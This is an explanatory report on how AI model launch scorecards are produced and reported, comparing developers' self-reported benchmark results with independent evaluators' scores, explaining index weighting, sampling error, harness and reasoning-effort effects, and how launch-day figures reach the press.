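# Independent scorecards at AI model launches and how developers target benchmarks

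## What a launch scorecard is and who publishes one

A launch scorecard is a public page or report that compares a newly released AI model's test results with those of its rivals. The company that built the model usually publishes one with the release. Independent organisations also test the model and publish their own scorecards, often on the same day. Buyers, journalists and investors use both to judge which company is ahead. This gives developers a reason to target the tests they expect people to cite, which can raise a model's scores more than it improves the model's abilities.

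OpenAI's launch of 17 November 2026 produced both kinds of scorecard. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented Astra as the model for a customer's "hardest projects". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gave the supporting figures the same day. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2, rival Anthropic's top public model, at 5% of the cost. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a set of scientific research tasks, OpenAI reported a new high, 9 percentage points above the older GPT-6 Astra.

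Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models, ranked Astra second on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one number (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra and passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (59), but it trailed Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Astra led on Terminal-Bench-Science, as it did in OpenAI's own results. Fable 5.2 led on hard physics problems, factual knowledge and a general reasoning exam.

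The two accounts don't contradict each other, because Agents' Last Exam is not one of the nine tests in the index. Someone who read only OpenAI's figures could conclude that Astra had overtaken Fable 5.2, while someone who read only the index would conclude the opposite. OpenAI also qualified its 5.5-point figure, Newsroom America reported, noting that the published Fable 5.2 result leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over. (Anthropic's service sends some requests flagged by its safety filters to a different Claude model.) The two models may therefore not have been scored on exactly the same tasks.

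### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A model's score depends on the rule as well as the tasks. For example, GDP.pdf, created by the company Surge AI, has questions about 100 professional documents totaling 4,592 pages, and graders check the answers against 1,275 criteria written by experts. A task counts toward the headline score only if the answer meets every criterion for it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the leading model in September, GPT-6 Astra, scored 33.2% under this rule. With partial credit, the same answers would have scored higher.

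A self-reported score is one that a developer measured and published for its own model, such as the 99.9% that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. An independent score comes from a body that did not build the model, as with the 65 that Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.2. The distinction depends on who ran the test, so a developer that runs a benchmark written by outsiders still produces a self-reported score. News coverage of records on "third-party benchmarks" can obscure who ran the test.

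Either kind of score depends on the prompts, tools, agent software, number of attempts and reasoning effort (roughly, how much work the model may put into an answer). Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.2, published on 9 November, compared models at different effort settings. It listed Fable at 49.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%, but Franzen (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable ran at a setting called Xhigh and Carbon at Medium. It is hard to say how much of the gap this explains, since more effort does not always help. Fable itself scored lower at its maximum setting than at Xhigh.

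The setup also includes any fallback models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the earlier Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation, collects published results and records which details are missing from them. It asks developers to disclose details such as the reasoning budget, the version of the agent software and the number of attempts. Its database keeps developers' and outsiders' results for the same model and benchmark in separate rows.

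A composite index is one number made by weighting and adding the results of several benchmarks. The best-known example here is the Intelligence Index. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5, which added two benchmarks, upgraded three and dropped three. Such changes make comparisons over time unreliable. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 at the start of September and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 65 in November, but the two scores come from different versions of the index, and the newer model had not got worse.

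Version 5 was meant partly to rely less on tests that anyone can download. Developers train models on huge collections of text from the web, which tend to include questions posted openly. The presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data is called contamination, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Vals AI, another testing company, writes in *About Vals* that this "quietly invalidates" later results. Evaluators usually guard against it with a held-out test set, meaning tasks or answers they do not publish. Vals AI bases its scores on private test sets, and benchmarks with private tasks or held-out answers now make up 60% of the Artificial Analysis index. One of them is a set of 40 difficult physics questions.

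Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that leading models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. HumanEval, a coding test, still separated leading models in early 2024. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* cites 84.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and 67% for OpenAI's original GPT-4. By the start of 2026, small, cheap models could easily solve coding tasks of that kind. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, with a score of 98%, which leaves the next model at most two points to gain.

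The launch window is the days around a model's release, when its scores get the most attention. Outsiders who want to publish in that window often need access before the public release. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 before release, with Anthropic's cooperation, and published on 1 September. The press also publishes quickly. Franzen covered the Fable 5.2 launch less than an hour after the announcement and counted Anthropic's new models ahead on 13 of 15 score lines.

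### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Micah Hill-Smith, who co-founded Artificial Analysis with George Cameron, described the AI version in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview. He said that once everyone is looking at a benchmark, researchers at the labs find ways to do better on it, and scores can rise without a matching gain in general ability. His example was competition mathematics, at which models had become exceptional. The same reasoning is somewhat useful in a coding agent, for example, but the benefit is "clearly not one for one".

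Hill-Smith did not regard this as cheating, and this report uses separate terms for the two. Benchmark targeting means directing development or testing at a benchmark because its result will be seen, whether or not users benefit. Benchmark gaming means raising a score in ways that do not improve the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. A company is targeting if it trains its model on many difficult mathematics problems because mathematics scores make headlines. The model gets better at mathematics, though perhaps at little else. If the company trains on the test's own questions and answers, it is gaming the benchmark, because the model can then repeat solutions it could not have found. Both practices raise the published score, so an outsider cannot tell from the score alone which one occurred.

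### How outsiders came to run the tests

Developers' own comparison tables came before independent scorecards. Shawn Wang, the host of the Latent Space podcast, recalled that before 2024 each new paper compared its model with competitors, and people copied the numbers into spreadsheets, but the numbers did not always match. A few outsiders were already running their own tests, including Stanford University's HELM project. In 2023, Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant and wanted to know the cheapest model that could handle each step of the job. Almost nobody was independently measuring accuracy, speed and cost across all the models on sale, so Hill-Smith and Cameron built a website that did, and launched it in January 2024.

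The founders soon decided they could not reuse the labs' figures, because each lab prompted its models differently. Hill-Smith's most extreme example was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, for which Google used an unusually elaborate prompting procedure to score higher than GPT-4 on MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The founders paid for the first tests themselves and told Latent Space that these cost hundreds of dollars in all. (The interview is friendly, and Wang is one of the company's backers.) Testing Fable 5.2 on the current index costs an average of $26.54 per task.

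A July 2024 check of several developers' tables by Chan, an AI safety researcher, supports the founders' case for outside testing. Chan found the same fault in them. Anthropic had launched Claude 3 Opus with an MMLU score of 86.8%, against 86.4% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 score dated from March 2023, and OpenAI had since released the improved GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where Chan could compare the two. OpenAI then announced GPT-4o with 88.7% on MMLU, but it had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step and listed rival models' scores without that help. Tested in the same way as the others, GPT-4o got 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4.

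Chan did not think the companies had set out to deceive. OpenAI disclosed its prompting method in a caption, Anthropic mentioned higher results for GPT-4 in a footnote to its report, and in Chan's experience Opus was slightly better than any GPT-4 model of the time. But the leads in the companies' tables were often smaller than the differences that the choice of method could make, and readers had no simple way to correct for that. An outsider who runs every model the same way removes at least this source of error.

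### The outside publishers

Some outside publishers are firms that run many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis has tested more than 500 models and also measures the speed and price of the cloud services that run them. It publishes its rankings for free and earns money from subscriptions and private testing. Vals AI focuses on professional work, with benchmarks for tasks done by lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors.

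Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site combines many of these votes into a ranking. Arena is a benchmark only in a loose sense, because visitors supply the tasks. It measures which answers people prefer, and those are not always the correct ones.

Research groups publish scores too, and independent scores can differ from one another as well as from the developer's. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has a composite index that does not always agree with the commercial one. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put the two models level. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Epoch's figures as 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable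 5.1 on software engineering.

METR, a research nonprofit, studies what AI systems can do without human help and what dangers follow. Some of its findings appear in developers' own documents. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the long technical report that accompanied the release, has a section on METR's assessment of Mythos, as shown in Mowshowitz's guide to the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos and Fable share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

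ARC Prize is a nonprofit foundation devoted to one family of benchmarks, ARC-AGI, which tests whether a model can solve unfamiliar kinds of puzzles. The foundation runs models on these puzzles itself, so readers can compare a developer's claim about ARC-AGI with the foundation's own result.

Governments also have testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They look mainly for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They sometimes test models before release, and they do not publish everything they find.

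## How an independent score is made and why it can differ from the developer's

Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index with a score of 58 when Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 in October. A score like that is based on about 6,250 attempts at 5,156 tasks, which range from single questions to jobs of several hundred steps. Artificial Analysis publishes its settings, graders and weights, so an outsider can follow most of the calculation.

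### Running the tests

Every model gets the same instructions, with no worked examples. Models that reason at length before answering run at a temperature of 0.6 unless their developer recommends another value. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. These models may write as much as the developer's service allows. If a request fails for technical reasons, the software retries it up to 30 times, and staff review anything still missing after that.

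On three of the nine benchmarks, the model reads a question and answers it. On the other six, it works as an agent, which means that software called a harness lets it run commands or use other programs and shows it the results. Artificial Analysis uses its own harness, Stirrup, for three of the six and one called mini-swe-agent for the two Terminal-Bench tests. The sixth, AutomationBench, comes with its own environment. All models therefore have the same tools, which may not be the ones their developers built for them.

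AA-Briefcase is the most elaborate of the nine. Its 91 tasks come from four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks. The model gets a computer with no internet access and many source files, such as spreadsheets, interview transcripts, emails and board papers. It has up to 500 turns to produce finished documents with the exact file names requested, and it can't ask questions. In the later weeks of a project, every model may receive the same standard version of the earlier work, so that a poor start doesn't harm its later work.

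Models can answer the same question differently on different attempts, so Artificial Analysis runs most of the smaller tests several times and averages the results. A model that solves a task once in three tries gets a third of the credit.

| Category | Benchmark | Weight | Tasks | Attempts at each | Who or what grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 | 1 | Panels of three AI models |
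| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 | Program |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 | One AI model |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 | Program and one AI model |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 | Program |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | 3 | Program |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 | 5 | Program |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | One AI model |
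| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | One AI model |

The general category has 4,000 of the 5,156 tasks but makes up only a quarter of the index, while the coding and science tests have 308 tasks between them and make up half.

### Grading

Programs do all the grading on four benchmarks, which make up 40% of the index. Each task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 has its own checks, which run separately from the machine the agent worked on. The task counts only if every check passes. AutomationBench gives partial credit for the share of objectives completed, but a model that breaks one of a task's rules gets no credit for that task.

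AI models do at least some of the grading on the other 60%. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna compares each final answer with the correct one. Judging AA-Briefcase is more subjective. Some of its checks are yes-or-no criteria, and others compare two submissions on the quality of their analysis or how professional they look. Artificial Analysis uses panels of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce the bias a judge might have toward work from its own model family. One model from the panel decides each verdict.

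The other tests have no such panel. A single OpenAI judge helps grade benchmarks worth 45% of the index, on which OpenAI's own models also compete. This is probably harmless when the judge only has to match an answer to a key, and Artificial Analysis chose Luna for that job after checking candidates against human graders. There is more room for favoritism on FrontierCode, where the judge uses a rubric to grade the quality of a code change, although the grading also uses ordinary software tests.

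Changing the grader alone can change a model's score. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders for three benchmarks and updated a fourth, and reported that more robust grading raised scores slightly. The same Claude Opus 5 model scored 61 in late July and 63 after the update.

### From nine results to one number

Eight of the nine benchmarks produce percentages. The ninth, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating, a type of score borrowed from chess that depends on which competitors a model beats and loses to. Artificial Analysis estimates these ratings with a statistical model that allows for unreliable judges, and fixes the scale by setting GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000.

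The index then converts the Elo rating to a fraction between 0 and 1 using the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000, with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. An Elo of 1500 gives 0.5, which at 15% weight adds 7.5 points to the index. Percentage scores don't need this conversion, so a score of 40% on HLE-Diamond, at 10% weight, adds 4 points. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, counts twice, with 10% of the index based on how many answers are right and 5% on how rarely the model guesses wrongly when it lacks the answer.

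The scores that Artificial Analysis published for Opus 5.5 in October cover half of its total:

- 46% on FrontierCode, at 15%, adds 6.9 points.
- 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, at 15%, adds 8.85.
- 68% on HLE-Diamond, at 10%, adds 6.8.
- 61% on CritPt, a physics test, at 10%, adds 6.1.

Together these come to 28.65. Since the total was 58, the remaining half of the weight must have supplied about 29 more.

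A total recalculated from the scores on the website may not exactly match the official one. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model joins the index, but the rating on the model's page can change later, as Raschka explains in the notes to an online gallery of language-model designs. The two totals are usually close. Raschka's category scores for Mistral Large 4 are 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, which average 26.05, compared with an official total of 26.0. That total also describes the model poorly, because its knowledge work score is about three times its science score.

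The weights are a matter of judgment, and close rankings depend on them. In October, GPT-6 Astra came second with 57, a point behind Opus 5.5. Astra scored four points lower than Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond and four points higher on Terminal-Bench-Science. Artificial Analysis could reasonably have given HLE-Diamond's 10% to Terminal-Bench-Science, which would have cut Opus 5.5's lead by 0.8 points. No model led on more than three of the nine benchmarks, and six models led on at least one.

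### What a one-point lead can support

Suppose a model scores 40% on the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond. Those questions are a sample of the many that experts could have written, and a different thousand would have given a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p) / n) for a model that gets a share p of n questions right. In this example, it is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) = 0.0155, or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so it runs from about 37% to 43%.

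Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks. The leader in October, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 67%. The same formula gives a standard error of 5.8 points and an interval of about 11 points each way. Even at 10% weight, an 11-point error would move the index by more than a point.

Running each task three times reduces this uncertainty only to the extent that a model's results vary from run to run. A model that always solves the same 44 of the 66 tasks and always fails the other 22 scores 67% on every run, so the repeats add nothing. Another set of 66 tasks could easily have included 40 or 48 that it can solve, so the score is still as uncertain a measure of its general ability at such work. If a model instead has a two-in-three chance on every task, its score varies between runs, and three runs amount to 198 independent attempts, which cuts the standard error to a little over 3 points.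 Real models are somewhere in between, with some tasks they always solve, some they never solve and some they solve only sometimes.

Averaging nine tests reduces both kinds of error. The formula, applied to Opus 5.5's four published scores, gives the index a standard error of about 1.3 points if the model either always or never solves each task, and about 0.7 if every attempt is an independent draw. The other five benchmarks add some more error.

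Artificial Analysis has given a smaller figure. For version 4.2, it estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%, based on experiments with more than ten repeats on certain models. Repeating the same questions only captures the variation between runs. That is the right error for someone who wants to know whether a second test on the same tasks would give the same score. It is too small for someone who wants to know which model is better at this kind of work. (Two models that take the same test do share its quirks, since an easy set of tasks helps both, so part of the error cancels when a reader compares them. How much depends on how similar the models are.)

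On either figure, a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Rounding makes it weaker, because 58 against 57 can mean a gap of almost two points or almost none. Artificial Analysis seems to agree, at least in part. Its *Opus 5* (2026) called that model "narrowly the most intelligent" on the index, with 61, but also "effectively tied" with Claude Fable 5, which had 60. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,853 Elo and Opus 5 at 1,824 on GDPval-AA, another test of office work, and noted that their confidence intervals overlapped.

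Larger gaps between scores are less likely to be due to chance. The three-point gap between Fable 5.2 (65) and GPT-6.2 Astra (62) is borderline, but GPT-6.2 Astra's five-point improvement over GPT-6 Astra is hard to attribute to luck.

The choice of benchmarks follows no formula, and it can matter more than any of the above. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 of the index and 12 behind on version 5, though the two versions came out only weeks apart. Smaller revisions also affect scores. Opus 5.5 went from 58 in October to 59 in Artificial Analysis' article of 17 November. Between those dates, the company regraded every model on CritPt, which may or may not fully explain the increase.

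An evaluator may also revise its scorecard around the time a model launches. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 on 4 September, the day after GPT-6 Astra came out. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, which it considered saturated, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Astra's launch-day score was therefore not comparable with later scores.

### How one model earns several scores

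So far the test setup has stayed fixed. When it varies, the differences can be much larger than sampling error.

Reasoning effort is the simplest case. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its maximum setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs about a tenth as much per task. Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at five settings, and it scored 57, 55, 55, 52 and 43 from the highest to the lowest. The number in the headlines was 57, but the default setting is medium, which scored 52 and took 6.6 minutes per task, compared with 19.2 at the highest setting. The last few points often cost the most. Fable 5.1 gained one point between its second-highest and highest settings, on the version of the index then in use, and each task cost $1.04 more.

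Prompts and repeated attempts can matter as much. Hill-Smith remembered Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the most extreme case. Google's technical report on the Gemini models (2023) gave Ultra 90.0% on MMLU and listed GPT-4 at 86.4%. GPT-4 had answered each question once, after seeing five worked examples. Google had Ultra write out its reasoning 32 times for each question and took the majority answer if enough of the attempts agreed. Otherwise, Google used the answer the model would have given on a single try.

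Ultra scored 83.7% on MMLU with GPT-4's method, lower than GPT-4, but it came out ahead with Google's method, even though that method raised GPT-4's score to 87.3%. Google openly published both models' scores under both methods, but which model was better at MMLU depended on the method chosen. GPT-4's method, which uses a single answer, is closer to ordinary use because few people ask a chatbot the same question 32 times and take the most common answer.

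Independent evaluators can also get different scores from each other for similar reasons. When Surge AI runs its own GDP.pdf benchmark, it sends each PDF to the document reader provided by the model's developer. When Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark, it extracts the text itself and adds images of the pages, because it wants to compare the models alone and considers the developers' document features part of the product around the model. The two companies also use different models as judges: Surge uses Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Artificial Analysis uses GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis warns that the scores are not directly comparable, even though the tasks are identical.

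Evaluators must also decide how to score refusals. When Claude Fable 5 refused a test prompt, they could count the refusal as a failure or send the prompt to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* calls the first approach "pure" and the second "practical". Artificial Analysis, which tested Fable 5 before launch, used the practical approach and recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index.

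Fallbacks can change a score substantially. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, the forerunner of HLE-Diamond, with Opus 4.8 taking over on 9% of the questions. Opus 4.8 scored about 46% on the whole test. If it did equally well on the questions it took over, it supplied around 4 of Fable's 53 points. Without them, Fable would still have come first, but by about 3 points instead of 7. The practical score is the relevant one for a customer who will have the fallback switched on. Neither method is quite right for a researcher who wants to know what Fable itself can do, because a refusal is weak evidence of whether the model knew the answer.

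### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

Agent software produced the widest gap on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of small two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed, and is not simply the share of games completed.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to ARC Prize's harness, the software that connects the model to the games. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had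 to work out the game again on every move. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the oldest part disappeared too.

OpenAI then ran the games with two settings it uses in its own products. The model kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and the software summarized a long history instead of cutting it off. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

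ARC Prize itself tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two setups, using games it does not fully publish. In the "Standard" setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
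|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI put the 99.9% near the top of its launch post. It is the best result in the adapted column, and nobody disputes it because ARC Prize's own run produced the same figure. Reasoning effort hardly affects the score in the adapted setup. It makes an enormous difference in the standard setup, where the model oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little. The standard run at maximum effort cost about $26,000 and the adapted one about $17,000, presumably because in the adapted setup the model keeps its earlier conclusions and does not have to work them out again.

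The choice of setup matters most when comparing companies' scores. Astra's 99.9% is 37 points higher than its score in the standard setup, so comparing it with a rival's standard-setup score would unfairly favor Astra.

Which score to use depends on what the reader wants to know. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, so a harness that discards the reasoning measures a product nobody uses. The adapted score therefore seems the better guide for someone who plans to use the model in those products.

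ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. It also believes that a future AI with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The standard score better shows how well a model performs without help from its developer's software, but it is not perfectly neutral. Even when every model uses the same harness, that harness can lower one model's score more than another's if their developers trained them to work differently. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, which is probably the best available solution, provided that people who repeat a score also repeat its label.

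Artificial Analysis also uses both approaches. It uses common harnesses for its Intelligence Index, but ran GPT-6.2 Astra inside Codex for its separate Coding Agent Index. Astra gained five points on the Intelligence Index and none on the Coding Agent Index. The indexes contain different tests, so the harness may not explain the difference.

### Epoch AI's check on self-reported scores

Honest differences in setup can explain much of the disagreement between developers and outsiders, but they do not rule out that developers overstate their results, and some episodes encourage that suspicion. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Copies from the early afternoon gave the model's hallucination rate, meaning how often it makes things up, as 4.2%. By 5:20 p.m. the post gave 2%, and four other measures had changed. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol had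 dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the post would give its best estimate of how the available models perform. The changes improved Astra's rate relative to Sol's, from about a third of it to about a fifth.

To look for a general pattern, Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with the scores from its own runs of the test. For each of eight companies, it used the best-performing model it had already tested.

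| Model | Developer's figure | Epoch AI's figure | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
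| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

No developer's figure was more than one standard error from Epoch's, so none of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also considered whether companies had inflated their scores by taking the majority answer from many attempts, as Google did with Gemini Ultra, and found no sign of it. If developers routinely made up their numbers or used undisclosed tricks worth five or ten points, some cases should have shown up in this comparison.

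The test could not have caught small exaggerations. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, it would flag a company's figure only if that figure differed from Epoch's by at least roughly 4 to 6 points. Six of the seven figures that companies reported themselves were higher than Epoch's. On average, the seven were 1.1 points higher, with a standard error of about 1, which is compatible with no excess. The eighth figure, for Mistral, came from another evaluator whose results the company had endorsed.

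Those standard errors may be too wide for comparing the two sets of scores. They are about the size expected from the choice of 198 questions, but Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so that part of the error should largely cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. With narrower error bars, a real gap of about a point in the developers' favor might have been detectable. Such a gap would not necessarily mean that anyone had cheated, since a developer usually knows which prompts and settings suit its model, and that alone could add a point.

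The sample is also narrow. Epoch looked at one benchmark and one strong model per company, from releases between 2023 and 2025, and it warns that other benchmarks may behave differently. Agent benchmarks give developers far more to adjust than a multiple-choice test does, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, so the same comparison on agent benchmarks would be more informative today.

Agreement between two scores also doesn't show that either one reflects ability. The GPQA questions have been online since 2023. If a model was trained on them, that would have raised Epoch's score just as much as the developer's.

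## How launch-day results reach the press, buyers and investors

People usually see one or two scores in a news story, a newsletter or a message from a colleague, often within a day of the launch. Few read the evaluator's methodology page. The scores that reach them depend partly on who had early access to the model and how quickly those with access published.

### From early access to the news

OpenAI sent VentureBeat its launch materials before the public release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and held a closed press briefing earlier that day, Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). The story went online twelve seconds after 11 a.m. in California, which suggests an embargo (an agreement not to publish before a set time).

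Some evaluators get early access too. Artificial Analysis and ARC Prize both published scores for GPT-6 Astra on release day. An Artificial Analysis index score requires thousands of attempts, which would have been difficult to complete that day without early access. Evaluators who test early presumably also agree with the developer on when they may publish.

Developers also let selected customers try a model, then quote them at launch. Basis, an accounting startup, said that GPT-6.2 Astra had halved its average time on long accounting jobs. In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra*, Riley (2026) repeated that figure on the trade site SiliconANGLE the same day, alongside OpenAI's benchmark scores.

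The developer chooses who gets early access. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complained that enthusiasts, but not skeptics, had seen the model in advance, and called this a sound marketing strategy that often misleads. The complaint applies more to testimonials than to scores. ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis published results for GPT-6 Astra on launch day that OpenAI would probably not have chosen to highlight.

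A model can also change between the early tests and the release. Some early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra said it got stuck in unproductive loops or abandoned tasks too soon. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch and that some reviewers had probably missed them (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). An evaluator who finished a week before launch could therefore publish an accurate score for a version that was never released.

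Once a model is out, bloggers and newsletter writers choose from the developer's figures and outside ones. The mix can vary from post to post, even on one blog. In November 2025, Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, labeled Moonshot AI's scores for Kimi K2 Thinking "self-reported" and added Artificial Analysis's own measurement. In August 2026, Willison's headline about Qwen 3.8 27B, a small Chinese model, gave only an outside score, 52 on the Intelligence Index.

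### The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in the news

When OpenAI launched its new models on 17 November, Newsroom America had published a story by 12:45 p.m. Eastern time, listing OpenAI as its source. Riley's story followed at 5:39 p.m. Artificial Analysis published its scores the same day. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, compared prices and showed how well the new models could draw a pelican riding a bicycle, an informal test Willison gives most new models.

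More outlets followed the next day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) led with prices and new restrictions on cybersecurity work. Keverenge's story for the consumer site Android Authority contrasted the benchmark results with the early testers' complaints. In Brazil, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) drew much the same contrast, with a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score in the headline. Rojas (2026) covered the launch for the technology site GCN on 19 November in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

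| Date | Story | Main figure | Credited to | Setup given beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Nov | Newsroom America | Agents' Last Exam: 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, 5.5 above Claude Fable 5.2 | OpenAI | In part: nine tasks missing from Fable's result |
| 17 Nov | Riley | The same two leads | OpenAI | No |
| 18 Nov | EconoTimes | Lower prices for Astra | OpenAI | Not applicable |
| 18 Nov | Keverenge | "New benchmark highs" at under a third of the old cost per task | Nobody | No |
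| 18 Nov | TecStudio | 100% on ARC-AGI-3; $4 per task | Artificial Analysis, for the cost only | No |
| 19 Nov | Rojas | Agents' Last Exam: 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | No |

Most of these outlets attributed the figures to OpenAI. Only TecStudio put an outside measurement in its headline or summary. Newsroom America published first and followed OpenAI's post most closely, but it included the one caveat about the comparison with Fable 5.2. Riley reported the same 5.5-point lead five hours later without the caveat.

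The 100% score also circulated without the detail that it came from ARC Prize's adapted setup. The standard setup gave 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On 6 December, nearly three weeks after the launch, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) did tell readers that the perfect score had needed a special setup.

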